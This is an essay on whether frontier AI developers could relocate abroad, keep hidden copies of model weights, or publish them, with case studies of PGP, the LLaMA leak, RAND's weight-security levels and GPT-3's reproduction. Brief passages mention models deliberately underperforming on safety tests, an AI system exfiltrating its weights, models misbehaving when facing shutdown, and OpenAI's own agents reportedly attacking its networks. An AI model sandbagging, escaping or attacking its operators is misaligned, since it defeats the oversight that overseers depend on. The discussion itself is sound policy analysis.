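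Some commentators think AI companies should leave the United States. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) urges them to move their headquarters and operations to a country that will promise not to interfere. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* offered American allies a plan for attracting a frontier lab.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the US government could stop a developer from moving abroad without going to Congress. It could use existing export control law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block dealings with foreigners once he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects that losing American control of a frontier model would count as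 such a threat. The government could then block transfers of money, equipment and intellectual property, including model weights. Leaving its chips behind wouldn't help the company, because it would still have to deal with foreign firms to rebuild. Under both laws, even attempting a prohibited transfer is a crime.

In the discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a defender of its argument accepts that American staff could probably move abroad and join foreign companies, but not take their old employer's intellectual property with them. Their new employer would have to reproduce the model, which takes chips and training time.

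### Why a developer might hide a copy, and why it probably wouldn't

The best reason to keep a hidden copy is that it costs little and protects against a loss that could be irreversible. If a government destroyed every known copy of a model, the developer would have to train it again to get it back, and it might no longer have the staff or the compute. Governments can also act quickly and on poor evidence, as Anthropic says Commerce did in June. A developer that feared harsher action might want a copy that no single government could destroy.

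A hidden copy could also discourage a government from trying to seize or shut down a model, since officials gain less from a raid if the developer still has a copy afterward. But the copy only deters officials who know about it, and once they know, they can order the company to hand it over.

The first drawback of keeping extra copies is the risk of theft. Each copy is another target, which is why developers are advised to keep weights in as few places as possible. A copy outside the company's own data centres would also lack their guards and monitoring. It might be safe from the American government but quite exposed to theft by Russian or Chinese intelligence.

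Criminal liability makes the plan hard to staff. People would have to authorise the transfer, copy the file past systems built to detect such copying, store it and look after the keys, and any of them could report the plan out of conscience or to avoid prosecution. Investors would also object. Leicht notes that the Pentagon dispute came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has to tell buyers about serious legal risks, and a secret plan to defeat the government's orders would be one.

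A company like Anthropic or OpenAI would clearly risk more than it gained by hiding a copy of its model's weights. The copy would protect the weights, but hiding it would put at risk the company's customers, staff and data centres, which are also part of its value. An employee who cared more about a model's survival than about the company might judge differently, but would be acting against both the employer and the government.

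### Whether some weights should be destroyed

All of this assumes that a developer should keep its models, but Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues in *On model weight preservation* that in some cases it shouldn't. Safety tests before release can't be trusted to find every dangerous ability, he argues, partly because a capable model may perform badly on purpose. Users have often discovered new abilities months after a model came out. He imagines that Anthropic learns after release that a model is extremely dangerous in biological weapons, hacking or self-improvement, and has to shut it down at once. If the company kept the weights, someone could steal them, or an AI system could get them out. Häggström concludes that in a severe enough case Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights, and that because such a case is plausible, it shouldn't have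 made the promise.

He accepts most of the case for preservation, agreeing that old models have commercial and scientific value and that their possible welfare deserves some precaution. But he rejects the argument that promising preservation will keep models from misbehaving when they face shutdown. He argues that a developer that needs such a policy to avoid provoking its model should never have built and deployed that model.

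Support for keeping weights doesn't depend on concern for model welfare, either. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the idea that current models have morally relevant preferences but fully supports archiving them. *Model weight preservation* treats welfare as a serious concern but argues that storing the weights may not help much. It compares weights to DNA, since a person who died wouldn't survive through a genetic twin grown later from a stored sample. The essay argues that Anthropic's promise is valuable mainly as a precedent for avoiding irreversible acts and for treating AI systems cooperatively.

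According to that essay, Häggström's worry is fairly compelling. One reply is that an unconditional promise might help humans make deals with AI systems that don't share their goals, but the essay expresses doubt that anyone would believe such a promise. It argues that a promise with safety exceptions would be better, and Anthropic's announcement lists none. As a compromise, one of Häggström's readers suggests that researchers study the dangerous model at an offline, heavily guarded site and then delete it on a fixed date.

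Storing a dangerous model offline seems better in most cases than destroying it immediately, because an offline copy is much harder to steal and researchers could study it to learn how the danger arose. Deletion also has a limited effect, since the developer still has the recipe to train a similar model and a rival may already be close to the same ability. But where the danger is severe, deletion could still be well worth it, because recovering the model would require a full training run instead of almost no effort.

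Häggström's scenario is also an argument against hidden backups, because whoever orders an emergency deletion needs to know where every copy is. A copy that could survive an unjust seizure would also survive a justified shutdown, and the people holding it would decide whether an order to surrender or delete it was legitimate.

### The release of PGP in 1991

Software developers have faced a similar choice before. In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden co-sponsored an anti-terrorism bill, the US Senate's *Senate Bill 266* (1991), with a clause that called for communications systems to "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of messages when the law authorised it. The clause expressed only the "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, and the official description added that it would not amend existing wiretap laws. Garfinkel, in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*,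 recalls that many readers nonetheless took it as a ban on encryption that the government could not break.

The clause alarmed Philip Zimmermann, among others. Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Boulder, Colorado, had been working on Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. He later described the clause in a court declaration as non-binding, but he had feared what would follow if it became real law. Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private* quotes him as saying "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground". He missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program, then gave it away in June 1991. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, wrote that he made it free to forestall any later attempt to suppress it.

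In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recounts that he sent the program to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists used around the world. The other posted it on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, and on many dial-up bulletin boards across the United States. Zimmermann asked for the Usenet posting to be labeled "US only" because he believed the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory. Thousands of people soon downloaded the program, according to Westword's *A Cure for the Common Code* (1993).

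RSA Data Security and the US government then tried to contain PGP. RSA, a company with exclusive rights to the patented method at PGP's core, pressed online services and universities to remove the program. WIRED's *Pretty Good Privacy Gets Pretty Legal* (1994) reports that Zimmermann agreed to stop distributing it, but copies appeared on servers in Europe and Australia, where the patent did not apply, and came back to America from there. The government objected to PGP's export, because American law classed encryption software as a munition. In February 1993 two customs agents visited Zimmermann, and in September a federal prosecutor demanded documents from two companies that dealt in PGP or related software. Johnson's *The Crypto Wars* puts the possible penalty at five years in prison and a million dollars in fines. Customs officers also stopped Zimmermann at Dulles Airport on his way home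 from a trip abroad and searched his bags twice. *Investigation of Phil Zimmermann* notes that they could have arrested him if he had been leaving the country with PGP on a floppy disk.

By then Zimmermann could not have recalled the program. He asked Westword how software could possibly not be exported when thousands of people had it. Publishing the source code also let other people repair the program. The first version used an insecure cipher that Zimmermann had designed, and an international group of volunteers replaced it in a second version in September 1992. MIT Press later printed the code as a roughly 600-page book, since exporting a book was legal and a foreign reader could scan it back into a computer. The government dropped its investigation in early 1996, and the export restrictions collapsed in 2000 (Zimmermann, 2021, *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*).

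The case doesn't show whether PGP would have survived a ban on its use, because the clause that frightened Zimmermann never became law. He credits a public outcry led by civil liberties groups. PGP did survive patent claims and export controls, but publication gave Zimmermann himself far less protection, and he had to face the grand jury.

### Where a frontier model differs from PGP

PGP fitted on a floppy disk, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, at one byte per parameter, would fill nearly two million of them. Modern networks are fast enough to make up for most of that difference, but printing the weights in a book, as was done with PGP's source code, is impractical. At two characters per byte and 4,000 characters per page, they would take 1.4 billion pages.

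The hardware is a bigger obstacle. PGP ran on a home computer, so anyone who copied it had the whole capability. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that developers who sell access over an API can cut off a user. It also warns against relying on either difference. Some of the actors governments worry about most are states, which have data centres. Open-weight models also keep improving, often with much lower hardware requirements.

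Recipients also learn different things from the two releases. Zimmermann says that Robert Morris, a retired National Security Agency official, told him in 2004 that the agency had particularly feared PGP's source code because it would show many people how to write such software. Weights give people a model's abilities but leave out most of the information about how to make it, so people who download a model can't build its successor in the way PGP's volunteers could.

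The legal protection is uncertain too. CounterPunch argues that because courts in the 1990s treated encryption code as speech, the First Amendment must protect AI models. Those courts considered source code that a person had written and others could read, and judges may not extend that protection to a model made up of trillions of numbers that training produced.

### Publishing the weights

Open-weight release is the strongest form of backup. It gives copies to thousands of people and companies in many countries, and no court has authority over all of them. Unlike a hidden copy, an openly released model can be run by cloud companies with their own chips, engineers and customers, so it stays in use even if a government shuts down the developer. Moonshot's releases have this effect, whatever its reasons for them.

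Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one. A government can't recall published weights, but it can restrict chip exports to make the model harder for some people to run well.

A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model and then publishes it to keep it from the government also gives it to competitors, and loses its exclusive access on the day of release. Mowshowitz notes that publishing even Anthropic's retired models would give away important trade secrets. Publication also rules out the emergency deletion that Häggström wants to keep possible. Zimmermann could accept the loss of control because he wanted everyone to have PGP and had given up the idea of making money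 from it.

A developer might try to avoid this by keeping the weights private but threatening to publish them if the government moved against it. The threat would be credible only if someone out of the government's reach already had the weights, so the developer would still need a hidden copy and face the legal risks that come with it. A false alarm or a disloyal keeper could also release the model permanently.

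Some users of open-weight models make copies because they fear government restrictions. After the orders of June 2026, contributors to *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, discussed how to prepare for limits on Hugging Face. One was downloading models to a home server mirrored at another site. Another carried portable hard drives to a second location. Others in the thread thought the fear absurd. Users could not copy Claude or GPT-5.6 this way because the weights are not public.

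## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the theft of model weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through an app or an API. Meta instead gave the weights to researchers, whom it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop, so it had to rely on every one of them to keep the files private.

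On Friday 3 March, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download LLaMA. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit household connection can download in about three hours. 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

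Meta sent takedown requests, but they did not remove the file from circulation. In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". They also doubted that Meta had much right to call the episode a leak, arguing that the company should have known the model would spread with so few protections, and that its chief AI scientist had said open models were key to its commercial success. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so even without the leak it might well have given up exclusive access to such a model within months.

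Others were building on LLaMA within weeks. Researchers at Stanford University retrained it to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. It adds that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence.

The leak ended Meta's exclusive access to LLaMA, but LLaMA was not the best model of its day. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March.

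### Why nobody can recall a leaked file

The link on 4chan led to a torrent, a small file that BitTorrent programs use to find and assemble a large one. The torrent lists a hash for each piece of the large file. A downloader's computer fetches the pieces from people who already have them, checks each against its hash and passes it on to others. Every downloader can therefore become a new source of an exact copy, and Meta had no reliable way to find out who the downloaders were.

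The weights are only numbers, so they don't expire and have no built-in way to restrict who runs them. A company that serves its model through an API can tighten a safeguard for every user at once, but Meta could not change the leaked copies. The senators described a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused the request, but LLaMA wrote the note.

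### RAND's five security levels

The developer of a closed model therefore has to prevent the first unauthorised copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, sets out what this would take. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

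| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Modern cloud services and standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Good industry practice everywhere, with all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, who can use the weights only through restrictive software |
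| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Critical protections built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except those in production use |

RAND treats centralising the copies of a model's weights as a precondition for many other protections. A developer can't guard a copy it has lost track of, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Keeping a hidden backup abroad would go against this advice, as does selling a model through several companies' clouds. In October 2023 OpenAI said it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By May 2025 Los Alamos also had a copy of o3. An offline copy at a nuclear weapons laboratory is probably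 among the safer ones, but OpenAI now depends on another institution's guards and staff to protect it.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a model could not be secure unless the developer cut the number to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets staff run experiments on a model without reading out the full set of weights would ease the conflict.

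The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The idea relies on a model being much larger than its answers. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, it could serve its users normally, while copying a 2.8-terabyte model through it would take 324 days. But an intruder who controlled a hundred such servers could copy the model in a little over three days. Researchers also sometimes have good reasons to move large amounts of data. Some of the experts considered these limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

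The disagreements were greatest at the top two levels. One view was that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and another was that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The security that developers have reached

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements, describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Such an attacker may spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still lists protection against such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

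Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, according to the policy as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It covers state-sponsored programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques, so it excludes a state that sets out to steal Claude in particular. This is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. Anthropic said it expected to need protection against states later, especially if AI greatly accelerated research. The paper gave Anthropic 10% for setting measurable security thresholds, because the company had stated only vaguely how much it would devote to containment.

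In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the ASL-3 protections still apply and that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry as a whole. The company also planned ambitious research projects to reach unprecedented security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that such goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that it had chosen two projects and begun work on them by 2 April. The public roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but also means outsiders can't judge how secure the company is.

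The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminals and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. It predicted that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. They wanted the intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies. That would help protect model weights from foreign governments, but it could also bring the American government closer to the weights.

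### Why the lack of confirmed thefts says little

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The LLaMA leak apparently doesn't count as theft because Meta had given out the files itself. RAND mentions a second, arguable leak of a model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model appears to have become public in 2026 either.

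On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights. Alper reports on the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and writes that few thefts of weights are known.

Intruders have reached other systems at these companies. Hackers got into Microsoft's email, and in 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents attacked the company's internal networks more than once, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. None of these incidents is known to have involved stolen weights.

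The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the developer would not find anything missing. A state that stole a model would want to use it quietly, and a developer that discovered the theft might not want to tell customers and investors. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions by advanced groups also go undetected for years.

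The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a state had stolen one, and an 80% chance that such a theft would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should then lower their estimate that one had occurred only to about 17%.

There is also some evidence that the weights have not been stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of training models on answers from theirs, and a company that already had the weights would have little reason to spend money on that. But a Chinese intelligence agency might have the weights without sharing them with Moonshot or DeepSeek, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

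### What a thief gains and lacks

A thief gets the finished model without paying for the research and training behind it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

The thief can also use the model without being monitored and remove its safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". The same would be true of a stolen model, and its holder would also have no licence to obey and probably no reputation to protect.

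A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps its chips, its customers and whatever it is training next. The developer also keeps most of the recipe, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as spread across code, documents, messages and people's knowledge. A spy can steal parts of the recipe separately, and some are small enough to pass on in a short conversation. The recipe would also help a rival build later models, but the rival would have to pay to train them.

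Khanna warned that the theft of an advanced model could wipe out America's lead with a single click, and *AI Security Priorities* says it could erase "potentially years" of advantage. Both probably overstate the effect of one theft of today's models. The thief would catch up but fall behind again when the developer finished a better model, unless it could steal that one too. The thief would also need enough chips to deploy the model widely, which a large state has but a criminal group doesn't.

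This could change if models begin to do most AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats a company close to that point as the main case for its highest level of protection, because the company would then gain more from using the model internally than from selling it to customers. A thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to develop its successor, so the missing recipe would matter much less.

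### How security lengthens exclusive access

Better security lengthens exclusive access only if theft would otherwise end it first. If a thief would succeed after two months and a rival would build an equal model after seven, stopping the thief extends the developer's exclusive access from two months to seven. Protecting the weights beyond that point doesn't extend exclusive access, though it can still keep the model away from criminals who could never have trained one.

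Security at SL3 or SL4 also keeps out only some attackers. A developer with such defences could believe that it alone had a capability when the most capable foreign intelligence agency had it too. Criminals, smaller states and the public would still lack it. That is safer for them than a leak like LLaMA's, but it leaves two powerful organisations with the capability, one of them secretly.

The strictest measures could shorten the developer's lead. Protecting the recipe against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Researchers who can't freely discuss their results will make slower progress, which gives rivals time to catch up.

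Limiting access to a few dozen people inside the company reduces the risk of theft, but it also means fewer employees can see what the model can do and how their leaders use it. Whether this gives those leaders more power depends on who controls access. RAND's SL3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive access to the weights, and Anthropic recommends that developers guard against insiders, including the chief executive. If an executive can waive those rules alone, that executive can use the model freely while the same security keeps everyone else out.

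## GPT-3: 23 months to the first full reproduction

GPT-3 is the best documented case from before 2025 of rivals matching a model without its weights. OpenAI described the language model, which has 175 billion parameters, in a paper in May 2020. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an API, but the paper gave the model's architecture and training settings, so other developers had part of the information they needed to reproduce it from the start.

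Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in late 2022, examines nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token, and had taken at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, came from projects that aimed for GPT-3's level and fell short. Cottier worked from papers and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, and he warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten.

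He reports that DeepMind, then Google's sister company, finished Gopher, a model clearly better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta published the first successful reproduction of GPT-3 itself, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

### Reproduction and incremental research

The two dates are far apart mainly because DeepMind and Meta had different goals. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if its developer trains it from scratch with the same architecture and it scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a model that is as good or better. For example, DeepMind's Gopher was larger than GPT-3, with 280 billion parameters, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo divided text into tokens differently. Cottier found that incremental research produced nine GPT-3-like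 models before Meta's OPT-175B. Their developers wanted better results, a model for another language, or something new enough to publish.

The 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as Cottier admits, and OPT-175B only just meets it. Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run a test. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group also trying to reproduce GPT-3, found that changing the scoring method on a multiple-choice test called MMLU raised a model's score about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. The change was to compare the probabilities the model gave to the full answers, rather than to their letters.

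A company that could build Gopher could almost certainly have built a plain GPT-3, so seven months is the better guide to how quickly a well-equipped rival could match it. The 23-month figure measures how long it took for someone with enough chips to want a faithful reproduction and be willing to share it. Cottier estimates that Meta's project took 78 days, after which Meta took about four months to publish. About 16 of the 23 months had therefore passed before Meta began.

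Even then, Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people were eligible. BigScience, an international collaboration, released a similar model called BLOOM later in 2022, and anyone could download it. By then Google had announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, so the public was getting the previous generation's model.

### What it took to catch up

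| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier thought each range in brackets was 90% likely to contain the true value. By his central estimates, the final training run made up only about a quarter of each model's compute cost.

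Cottier ranks compute as the largest obstacle. He estimates that an average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, and about 31 times as much as it would have cost to collect GPT-3's raw training text. He was 85% confident that in the first two years every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with more than $10 million, working either alone or with universities or a state body.

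Expertise comes second, and salaries understate its importance because few people had ever trained a model this large and a follower could not quickly hire them. Money and expertise can partly substitute for each other. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven AI labs had the people and chips to reproduce GPT-3. With $10 million, a group could make more mistakes, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience in training large models might be enough.

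Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the data. According to Cottier, they didn't know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably models would improve as they were made larger. OpenAI's paper showed them both. His ranking of the obstacles therefore applies mostly to followers with fewer resources.

### What the papers left out

OpenAI's paper described the finished model and the settings that worked, but said much less about how to keep a training run going on hundreds of chips for weeks. The logbook Meta published with OPT-175B shows how much of the work went into this. Meta trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. In about two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they replaced more than 100 machines. At times the model's error also shot up. The team usually went back to a saved version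 and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm partway through, saw no benefit and changed back.

EleutherAI had similar trouble with GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model. In its history of the project, EleutherAI recalls spending two weeks getting the connections between its chips to work well. The group then began training without enough storage for all the saved versions of the model it wanted to keep, so someone had to move files by hand before the disk filled up. More than once everybody forgot, and the run crashed. After training, a bug in the code that joined the model's pieces together lowered its test scores, and the group's first announcement wrongly ranked it below a smaller model.

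None of this is secret or especially clever, but a team that has already made these mistakes saves weeks of expensive chip time. Some of the experience also spreads through shared software. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a free program for training large models across many chips, was part of the code for both OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier estimates a lack of open code still delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. He thinks publishing all of a model's training settings saves a follower only about 8% of the compute.

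### Publicity and delayed publication

OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and published it without its usual blog post. Public interest stayed low until July 2020, when people with early access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working code. Google searches for the model then rose from 1–2% of their peak to the peak within about two weeks.

Cottier thinks publicity sped up followers the most, ahead of donated compute and free software. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on larger models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. The evidence for this is thin. A DeepMind researcher told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", while a former Google engineer found it impressive but not surprising. DeepMind had also begun planning larger models before the paper came out.

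OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publishing their results. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published four months earlier than it did. DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021, a year after training the model, and he thinks it could have published nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading.

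These dates allow a rough calculation of exclusive access. If OpenAI finished in October 2019 and DeepMind in December 2020, OpenAI had this level of ability to itself for about 14 months, assuming that nobody else had an unannounced model. Readers of the two papers saw a gap of 19 months:

public lag = 14 + 12 − 7 = 19 months

The public lag was longer than the gap between the models' completion dates because the follower held its model back longer than the leader did. Cottier's date for the leader's completion is a low-confidence guess, so the 14-month gap could easily be off by a few months either way.

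Cottier expected the leading developers to publish less, and OpenAI soon did. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training methods. GPT-3 is therefore an imperfect guide to later models, although DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months despite OpenAI's secrecy.

### Could EleutherAI have done it sooner?

One could object that the 23-month figure is a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to reproduce, because EleutherAI could have done it earlier but chose to prioritize other work. Its founders started the group in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3. On an early project page, EleutherAI wrote that its code should be able to handle models of GPT-3's size, and that it had trained a model with 200 billion parameters for a single step.

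EleutherAI later chose to give up the goal. After it released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, several leaders left for other organisations. By the end of that year, other developers had published models as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI says it had trained large models only so that researchers could study them, and that it then felt free to do that research instead.

But its own account of the earlier period is mostly about a lack of chips. Google's free computing programme was too small for the job, and a worldwide shortage of graphics processors then stopped the work until CoreWeave, a cloud company, had built a cluster for it. The difference in scale was also large. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

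GPT-NeoX-20B: 6 × 20 billion × 400 billion = 4.8 × 10²²

GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³

Reproducing GPT-3 would have taken about six and a half times the compute EleutherAI used for its largest model. A full training run takes roughly 90,000 steps, so completing one step is little evidence of how a full run would go.

Sid Black, who led much of the work at EleutherAI, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the skill to reproduce GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this overconfident, but gave the group a better than 20% chance of having succeeded by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start. That would have cut the 23 months to about 20. The objection is right that willingness matters, but it applies more to Google and Meta, which could have paid for a faithful reproduction in 2020, than to EleutherAI.

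### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Waiting also made reproduction cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's. Better chips could explain much of the difference, because Nvidia's A100 was up to six times as efficient as the V100 OpenAI had used. In 2022, DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, showed how to cut the compute for a GPT-3 equivalent by roughly another two-thirds.

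Researchers call this second kind of saving algorithmic progress, in which better methods and data lower the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of its speed differ widely. Research from 2024 estimated that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) placed models that had taken different tests on a common scale and compared how much compute developers had needed for the same ability at different dates. It found somewhat faster progress than earlier studies had, but its results were broadly in line with theirs. In the same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, argued that the compute needed to catch up with an existing level might be falling as much as 60-fold a year.

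*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) found much slower progress for small models. It started from an estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Important inventions from that period, when tested in small models, accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the remainder came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, which process all the words of a passage in parallel during training. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so developers of small models gained far less over those years than developers of large ones, and no single yearly rate is correct for both.

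The choice of measure also matters. Some researchers measure how well a model predicts text, which mostly captures improvements in the first stage of training. Others use scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming, which also rise when a developer adds better data or further training for those tasks. A recent small model may do well partly because it was distilled from a stronger one. Its developer's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, which makes the small one look very efficient.

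Those savings are real for someone trying to catch up, and a high rate may be the relevant one for them. But part of that rate depends on being able to learn from a stronger model, which the leader doesn't have.

The rate makes a great difference to how long a high price keeps others out. If a training run costs *C*₀ today and the cost of the same result falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cost after *t* years is

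*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

Take a run that costs $100 million, with one rate of three times a year and another of 16, which lies between the lower and the highest estimates:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 3x a year | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| Cost falls 16x a year | $100 million | $6.3 million | $0.39 million |

After two years, a well-funded start-up could pay for the run at the lower rate, and a university department could at the higher rate. The price would drop below $10 million after about 25 months at the lower rate and ten months at the higher rate. These estimates assume that chip prices stay the same and cover only the successful run.

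### Retraining GPT-2 as a check

GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, offers a rare chance to compare such rates with actual prices over several years. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. In January 2026, Karpathy used nanochat, his public project for training small chat models cheaply, to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. Training took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

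The nanochat leaderboard shows the time dropping to 2.76 hours by 5 February. RepoPilot, a site that automatically summarizes software projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours on 14 March. At January's price of $24 an hour for the eight chips, that run would cost about $40.

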